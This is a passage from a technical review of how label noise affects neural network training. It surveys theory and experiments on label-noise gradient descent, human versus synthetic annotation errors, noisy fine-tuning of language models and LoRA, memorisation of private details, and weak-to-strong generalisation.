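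In *Label noise (stochastic) gradient descent implicitly solves the Lasso for quadratic parametrisation*, Pillaud-Vivien, Reygner and Flammarion (2022) studied a continuous-time version of the same kind of model. They proved that training with label noise implicitly solves a Lasso problem, which is linear regression with an L1 penalty, and gave conditions under which it identifies the non-zero weights.

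Adding equal Gaussian noise to all the weights does not have the same effect. HaoChen and colleagues explain the difference with a random walk in which each step multiplies v by 1 + η or 1 − η with equal chance. The average of v never changes, but with η = 0.1 its typical value falls from 1 to 0.007 after 1,000 steps, because one step up and one step down multiply it by 0.99. Each move is proportional to v, so small weights move little and tend to stay small. If the noise has the same size everywhere, v spreads out instead. HaoChen and colleagues also proved that, in the quadratic model with n ≤ d/3, Gaussian noise usually does not lead to a stable distribution of weights.

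### Misclassified examples shrink the weights

For classification, the size of the weights gives another view of the same process. In a ReLU network without separate additive constants, doubling the weights W of one layer doubles the output f. For a label y of ±1, a gradient step therefore changes the squared size of W to

‖W‖² + 2ηg yf(x) + η²g²‖∇f(x)‖²

where g is the size of the loss's slope and ∇f(x) covers only the weights in W. If the network misclassifies the example, yf(x) is negative, so a small enough step shrinks the layer. Cornacchia, Hazła and colleagues (2021), in *Regularization by Misclassification in ReLU Neural Networks*, proved this for every layer of such a network.

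If each label flips with probability p at every step, even an example that the network has learned counts as misclassified part of the time. Let f now be the output in favour of the given label. With the logistic loss, the average change in ‖W‖² for small steps is

2ηf × [1/(1 + e^f) − p]

The example makes the weights grow until f reaches ln((1 − p)/p), which is 1.39 for p = 20%, and shrinks them if f goes higher. Without flips, f could grow indefinitely.

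The same identity shows how fixed errors differ. A fixed wrong label shrinks the weights as long as the network predicts the true class. Once the network has memorised the wrong label, yf(x) is positive and the label makes the weights grow.

Cornacchia and colleagues also found that label noise reduces the number of active neurons. They trained a network with 240 hidden neurons to tell points on the surface of a 60-dimensional cube from points on a slightly smaller one, using 240 examples. Replacing each label with a random one 20% of the time lowered test error from 49% to 21% and the typical number of active neurons from 94 to 47, but training took longer. With completely random labels, their networks stopped working, either because the weights shrank to almost zero or because the neurons stopped responding.

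In *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues studied wide linear networks with two trainable layers. Ordinary training barely moves the first-layer weights of these networks. Label noise makes the second-layer weights oscillate, which gradually shrinks the first-layer weights. The length of this first phase scales as 1/(η²σ²), as in the quadratic model. In the second phase, the neurons can then align with the true pattern. The proof for the second phase uses plain gradient descent, so it does not show that label noise also helps the neurons align.

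### Learning a weak signal

Huang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization*, studied a network that can memorise noise in its inputs. Each input has two patches of d numbers. One patch is yμ, a fixed signal μ multiplied by the true label y = ±1. The other is Gaussian noise with variance σₚ² in every direction perpendicular to μ. The network applies m filters per class to both patches, squares the positive responses and adds them up. Only the filters are trained, using the logistic loss.

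The network learns the signal μ from all n examples but memorises each noise patch from only one. Early in training, the learned signal therefore grows at a rate proportional to ‖μ‖² and each memorised patch at a rate proportional to σₚ²d/n. Memorisation is faster if the signal-to-noise ratio ‖μ‖/(σₚ√d) is below about 1/√n. Plain gradient descent then fits the labels using the noise patches, and the gradient shrinks towards zero before the network has learned the signal.

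Label-noise gradient descent flips each label with probability p at every step. Huang and colleagues' theorem assumes small random starting weights, a low signal-to-noise ratio and at least about n² dimensions. The flip rate p must lie between a constant times log(d)/√(mn) and a small constant. With high probability:

- Plain gradient descent reaches any chosen training loss but misclassifies at least 24% of new inputs.
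- Label-noise gradient descent keeps a substantial training loss, but at a suitable stopping time its test error is at most 2e^(−Cd/n²), where C is a constant.

The main simulation used 200 examples, 2,000 dimensions and a 10% flip rate. Plain gradient descent brought the training loss close to zero and generalised poorly. With label noise, the training loss stayed around 0.5 while test accuracy kept improving. Flip rates of 30% and 40% also helped. These improvements occurred at d/n² = 0.05, well outside the range where the theorem gives a useful bound.

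Huang and colleagues also trained VGG-16 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with a 20% label flip rate and varying amounts of noise added to the images' fine detail. Label noise improved test accuracy at every level of image noise, and the improvement grew as the images became noisier.

The step size η may matter more than the theorem suggests. Once memorised noise has brought every output to ln((1 − p)/p), the average gradient is zero for the signal as well. Random flips keep the memorised part slightly below that level, for the same reason that HaoChen and colleagues' random walk shrinks, and this leaves a gradient that lets the signal grow. But that gradient is proportional to η, so with very small steps the signal should almost stop growing. The theorem has no lower limit on η, so either it should have one or this estimate leaves out another source of growth.

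### Gains in image networks

In several experiments, label noise mainly compensated for a poor training set-up. HaoChen and colleagues trained VGG19, a 19-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-100 with large batches. Adding label noise improved validation error by about 15%, matching small-batch training, while the best Gaussian noise improved it by only about 2%.

Damian and colleagues started ResNet18s from two solutions that fitted all the correct CIFAR-10 training labels but generalised poorly. One came from full-batch gradient descent and had 76% test accuracy. The other had 48%, because the network had first memorised random labels and then learned the correct ones. Ordinary SGD would stay at either solution. Training with 20% label flips brought the first network up to the accuracy of ordinary SGD from a random start, and the second to within 1% of it.

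The gains were smaller from ordinary starting weights. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues found that flipping labels at rates of 5%, 10% and 20% raised the accuracy of a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 without weight decay or momentum by about 1.5%. The networks also kept more of their accuracy when the researchers deleted weights. Cornacchia and colleagues tested label smoothing, which trains on the average of the noisy labels, on a 20-layer ResNet. The share of active neurons in the layer before the output fell from 46.9% to 27.5%, but accuracy stayed slightly above 92%, so sparser activity does not guarantee better generalisation.

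### Noise rate, loss and time

The strength of the penalty depends on both the loss function and the flip rate. The table gives Damian and colleagues' results for two classes. The target is the output that minimises the average loss, and σ² is the value to use in the penalty formula.

| Loss | Target output | σ² | At p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | ln((1 − p)/p) | p(1 − p) | Target 1.39, σ² = 0.16 |
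| Squared | 1 − 2p | 4p(1 − p) | Target 0.60, σ² = 0.64 |
| Exponential | ½ ln((1 − p)/p) | 1 | Target 0.69, σ² = 1 |

With the logistic loss, raising the flip rate from 5% to 20% more than triples σ². Raising it from 20% to 50% increases σ² by only a little more than half and reduces the target to zero, so the labels no longer carry any information. With ten classes, the flip rate can go higher before this happens, which is why the network in *DisturbLabel* could still learn from mostly wrong labels.

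The number of steps needed to drift along the valley floor is roughly proportional to B/(η²σ²), so halving the learning rate quadruples it. With a learning rate of η = 0.1, a batch size of B = 256 and 20% of labels flipped under the logistic loss, this expression gives 160,000 steps, or about 800 epochs of CIFAR-10. The actual time also depends on how quickly the squared gradient changes along the floor. Momentum of 0.9 makes the penalty ten times as strong.

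Large steps also change the form of the penalty. In Damian and colleagues' formula, a direction with ηh = 1 contributes 1.4 times as much as in the small-step approximation, and one with ηh = 1.9 contributes about three times as much. Large learning rates therefore penalise the steepest directions most.

### Does fresh noise protect against fixed errors?

If an image of a 3 has the fixed label 8 and we flip labels afresh on each pass with probability 20%, the network is still trained on the label 8 in 80% of its passes over that image. Fresh noise does not correct the label, and when it is weak, it only influences which of the solutions that fit the wrong labels the network reaches. In the quadratic model with ±1 features, the network reaches the one with the smallest L1 norm. Similar solutions still had an error of 0.26σ² in the earlier case with 400 examples and 20,000 Gaussian features,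 where σ² was the variance of the fixed label errors.

Stronger fresh noise could stop the model from fitting those errors. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the usual L1 strength for suppressing them is √(2 ln(d)/n), or 0.22 in this example. Fresh label noise supplies a strength of ησ², where σ is now the standard deviation of the fresh noise. With η = 0.01, σ must be about 4.7 to match 0.22, nearly five times the standard deviation of the fixed errors. This estimate is rough because the derivation assumes small fluctuations.

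The image experiments do not test this kind of protection, since the labels were correct before the researchers added fresh noise. The closest test is Damian and colleagues' second starting point, where a ResNet18 recovered from having memorised random labels, but only after the correct labels had replaced them. The networks in these experiments were also modest in size, and the proofs that label noise recovers a pattern cover only quadratic and two-layer models, so we cannot tell from either how much fresh noise would help a large pretrained model.

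## Do these findings hold for pretrained models and natural labelling errors?

Most of the experiments so far used random label errors, and most trained small networks from scratch on images or arithmetic. In practice, people often fine-tune a pretrained model, training it further on a smaller dataset for a particular task. The wrong labels in that dataset come from human annotators or other models. These errors depend on the input, so a network can learn some of them as a pattern instead of memorising each one.

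### When similar examples share an error

Suppose a cluster in the earlier linear example has 100 images with true label +1, and we mislabel 20 of them as −1. If we pick the 20 at random, the errors lie in weak directions with s² = 1. The model's average prediction for the mislabelled images keeps the correct sign until about t = 0.47, and an L2 penalty of λ = 1.7 keeps it correct permanently.

Suppose the 20 images look alike and annotators misread all of them in the same way. Their shared features form a direction with s² = 20. The prediction becomes wrong at about t = 0.02, before the model has finished fitting the cluster average, and only a λ above 71 prevents this. Twenty unusual images whose true label is −1 would produce the same training data, so a penalty that large would also stop the model from learning their correct label.

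Shared errors also make early stopping on noisy validation labels less reliable. When errors are random, accuracy on the noisy labels rises and falls with accuracy on the correct labels. But if annotators make the same mistake on 5% of all images, a network that learns the mistake gains five percentage points of accuracy on the noisy labels and loses five on the correct ones.

### Human and synthetic errors compared

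For *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid online workers to relabel the training images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The resulting datasets, CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, contain both the workers' labels and the original ones. Three workers labelled each CIFAR-10 image. About 18% of their individual labels were wrong, and taking a majority vote reduced this to 9%. A "worst" set, which uses a wrong label whenever any of the three workers gave one, has 40% noise.

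For comparison, Wei and colleagues created a set of synthetic labels. They mixed up each pair of classes as often as the workers did, but chose the mislabelled images at random within each class. The two sets of labels therefore differ only in which images are mislabelled. The table shows the clean test accuracy of a 34-layer ResNet after ordinary training.

| Dataset | Labels wrong | Human errors | Synthetic errors | Gap |
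|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, majority vote | 9% | 87.8% | 92.1% | 4.4 |
| CIFAR-10N, one worker per image | 17% | 85.0% | 91.0% | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10N, worst | 40% | 77.7% | 86.7% | 9.0 |
| CIFAR-100N | 40% | 55.5% | 56.7% | 1.2 |

With the original CIFAR-10 labels, the network reached 92.9%. In the worst set, human errors therefore cost 15 points and synthetic ones only six.

The gap on CIFAR-100N is much smaller. For a few of its classes, such as shrew and streetcar, workers chose one wrong class more often than the right one. The synthetic version keeps this pattern, which may partly explain why it is almost as harmful as the human labels. Some of the human "errors" are also defensible. For example, when a photograph shows a man holding a flatfish, the official label is usually "flatfish", but workers tended to choose "man".

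Early-learning regularisation did 1.6 points better with human errors than with synthetic ones on the worst set, so human errors are not harder for every method. The early predictions it relies on must still have been useful.

### Learned mistakes and memorised ones

In *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise*, Lim, Larson and Leach (2024) separated memorised errors from learned ones by training 1,500 ResNets on CIFAR-10N, using one worker's label per image and leaving out a different random selection of examples each time. If a network predicts an image's wrong label only when that image is in the training set, it has memorised the label. If it predicts the wrong label even without the image, it has learned the mistake from other images.

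Networks learned more of the human errors in this way than of the synthetic ones, many of which they did not fit at all. The learned errors formed tight groups of similar images, often labelled as the most similar other class, such as deer labelled as horses. The memorised fraction includes learned mistakes as well as memorised ones, so it can overstate memorisation when the errors are human.

Lim and colleagues tested the effect of such groups by flipping the labels of whole clusters of similar CIFAR-10 images. At 35% noise, ordinary training and several methods designed for noisy labels scored 4.5 to 9 points lower with these errors than with the same share of errors on images near class boundaries. Grouped errors can therefore do more harm than errors on ambiguous images.

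Some signs of memorisation also appear with human labelling errors. Bathula and Joshi found that the effective rank of the last layer's gradients also rises and then falls when a ResNet18 trains on the worst set.

### Fine-tuning language models on noisy data

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (April 2026) tested three pretrained language models: GPT-2 (124 million parameters), Qwen2 (500 million) and Llama-2 (7 billion). The tasks were classifying reviews as positive or negative, answering questions about a passage, and translating English into French. The researchers corrupted 20%, 30% or 40% of the training examples with wrong labels or answers, typing errors, or grammatical errors. The table shows the results for wrong labels or answers, with reviews scored by accuracy and questions by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer.

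| Task and model | Clean | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, GPT-2 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 |
| Reviews, Qwen2 | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
| Reviews, Llama-2 | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |
| Questions, GPT-2 | 35.5 | 33.7 | 32.6 | 31.6 |
| Questions, Qwen2 | 68.0 | 60.9 | 51.9 | 49.7 |
| Questions, Llama-2 | 85.7 | 79.0 | 52.2 | 73.9 |

Typing and grammatical errors in the input had little effect, and sometimes scores rose slightly. Wrong labels did far more damage, but the individual figures are unreliable. Repeating the Llama-2 review experiment at 40% noise with three other random seeds gave accuracies of 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2%. GPT-2's 75.5% comes from flipping the labels of especially influential examples, while random flips gave 82.3%.

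The study also compared models trained on clean data with models trained on noisy data, layer by layer. It used a similarity score that equals 1 when two models arrange the test examples in the same way. Early layers stayed similar, while later layers, which hold more information about the task, usually diverged more. Models trained on clean data with different seeds scored at least 0.89, compared with 0.11 to 0.42 under noise. Attention patterns, which determine how much each word draws on the others, changed little.

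This does not show that the later layers store the wrong labels, because changes in earlier layers also affect later ones. The study did not measure the memorised fraction, and most runs lasted only two or three epochs, without weight decay. Some of the damage may therefore come from learning the task less well rather than from memorising errors.

### Low-rank fine-tuning

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes each pretrained weight matrix and trains only a correction BA, where B has r columns and A has r rows. For a 768 × 768 matrix with r = 8, it trains 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824. LoRA cannot make changes of rank higher than r. Spectral weight decay, which helped BERT resist wrong labels in Andriianov and colleagues' experiments, only discourages high-rank changes.

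*Towards Robust and Generalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Noisy Label Learning* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2024) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning of BERT. One task was to sort banking queries into 77 types. The table gives the best test accuracy during training and the average test accuracy over the last few epochs.

| Noise | Full, best | Full, last epochs | LoRA, best | LoRA, last epochs |
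|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% uniform | 88.8% | 83.4% | 89.2% | 88.3% |
| 40% uniform | 84.3% | 72.6% | 86.8% | 85.8% |
| 60% uniform | 78.2% | 58.5% | 81.9% | 77.5% |
| 40% asymmetric | 66.9% | 54.6% | 64.5% | 61.8% |

LoRA's main advantage is that it loses less accuracy after the best epoch. At 60% noise, accuracy fell almost 20 points from its peak with full fine-tuning and about four with LoRA. Stopping training near the best epoch would therefore remove most of the difference. When the errors were asymmetric, favouring particular wrong classes, LoRA's best accuracy was lower than full fine-tuning's.

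In a separate test on film reviews, LoRA fitted the wrong labels less closely than full fine-tuning did. But the noise also made LoRA fit the correctly labelled examples much less closely than it did on clean data, so limiting the rank does not reduce the fit to wrong labels alone.

LoRA's advantage over full fine-tuning also seems to depend on how long training lasts. In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, GPT-2 trained for three epochs at 40% noise reached 73.9% with LoRA and 75.5% with full fine-tuning. Three epochs may have been too few for full fine-tuning to memorise much.

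LoRA loses its protection against label noise when its rank is high enough. Steele (2026), in *Why LoRA Resists Label Noise*, trained a small language model on news topics for 50 epochs. Ranks 2 and 4 could not fit all the wrong labels, while ranks 32 and 64 came close to fitting every label even at 40% noise. Steele explains this by counting the free parameters in a rank-r correction to a d × k matrix. There are r(d + k − r) of them, so a 768 × 768 matrix has 6,128 at rank 4 and 94,208 at rank 64. The count is a rough guide, because it applies to fitting exact outputs with one matrix, whereas a classifier only has to choose the labelled class.

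### Private details and long training

In *TRAP* (September 2026), Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues studied how fine-tuned language models memorise private details, such as phone numbers in student essays and the diagnoses of individual patients. Unlike wrong labels, these details are correct, but a phone number resembles a random label error in that nothing else in the data predicts it.

In models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters, memorisation kept rising after the epoch with the lowest validation loss and levelled off at roughly ten times that epoch. Stopping training at the lowest validation loss prevented much but not all of the memorisation. In the essays, memorisation was already rising before that point, because the ordinary text determines when validation loss reaches its minimum.

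When 1% of the examples had unpredictable answers and the rest were learnable, the model memorised those answers more strongly than when it trained on the unpredictable examples alone. The learnable examples kept lowering the validation loss, so training continued for longer and the model saw the unpredictable ones more often.

Weight decay, dropout and most other standard regularisers barely reduced memorisation. LoRA worked well on the essays, but on the clinical cases it suppressed memorisation only by losing most of the benefit of fine-tuning. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues instead trained two models on separate halves of the data and penalised the first wherever it gave a word a much higher probability than the second did. In principle this could also catch random wrong labels, but it would miss mistakes that annotators repeat in both halves, because both models would learn them.

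### Small slips and broken reasoning

Language models also learn from worked solutions, which can be partly right. *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, on solutions to competition mathematics problems. A larger model wrote most of the solutions, including some that it was asked to make deeply flawed, with invented formulas and false lemmas. The table shows the best test accuracy during training.

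| Training solutions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Human-written, correct | 17% |
| Model-written, correct answers | 23% |
| Model-written, wrong answers | 19% |
| 25% deeply flawed, the rest with correct answers | 18% |
| 50% deeply flawed | 14% |
| 75% deeply flawed | 12% |
| 100% deeply flawed | 8% |

Solutions with wrong final answers did much less harm than deeply flawed ones. The researchers checked ten solutions with wrong answers and found only minor problems in six, while four of ten solutions with correct answers were fundamentally flawed. The final answer is therefore a poor guide to how much useful reasoning a solution contains. Chandra and colleagues cite a similar 2024 result by Havrilla and Iyer, who found that language models tolerate many isolated miscalculations but are very sensitive to errors that corrupt all later steps.

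The comparison with human solutions partly reflects style, since accuracy rose from 17% to 20% when the larger model paraphrased those solutions. Correctness mattered more in Countdown, a puzzle that requires an exact sequence of arithmetic operations to reach a target number. The same small model reached 36% accuracy on Countdown after training on correct solutions and 16% after training on wrong ones.

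### Learning from a weaker model

In 2023 Burns and colleagues studied weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong model trains on labels from a weaker one. *Trust Functions* (2026) summarises the results since then and reports that the strong model can outperform the weaker model but falls short of a model trained on true labels. It also tends to inherit the weaker model's systematic mistakes.

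*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves that, in its regression model, training on biased weak labels does not recover the true function even as the data grow. According to the paper, Burns and colleagues recommend training on the weak labels for only a few epochs.

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) measured overfitting to weak labels in a synthetic classification task. The researchers trained a weak model, the teacher, on 5,000 correctly labelled examples, then trained a stronger network on the teacher's predictions. With 75 weakly labelled examples, the strong network fitted every label but was hardly more accurate than the teacher. With 2,000, it fitted the weak labels and still generalised better than the teacher. With 20,000, it surpassed the teacher early in training and then got worse. The larger dataset may have made the teacher's mistakes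 easier to learn as a pattern.

### What remains untested

There is little evidence on how weight penalties and training length affect the way pretrained models handle label noise. Andriianov and colleagues tested penalties on BERT, but only with random errors, and Kim and colleagues compared the best and last epochs without varying weight decay. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) found in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* that stronger weight decay during pretraining reduces overfitting and helps language models gain more from later fine-tuning, but this result does not concern wrong labels.

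None of these language-model experiments with wrong labels tested an L1 penalty on individual weights, varied depth on its own or resampled the wrong labels during training. None looked for a second fall in test error long after the model had fitted the wrong labels, or for weight decay strong enough to make the model stop fitting them.

Mislabelled examples may be harder to discard when the errors are systematic. In the earlier calculation for modular addition, weight decay removes a memorised label once the penalty on its weights exceeds the benefit of fitting it. If 20 similar examples share one mistake and the same weights can fit all of them, the benefit is 20 times as large for the same penalty, so weight decay would have to be 20 times as strong to remove the mistake.
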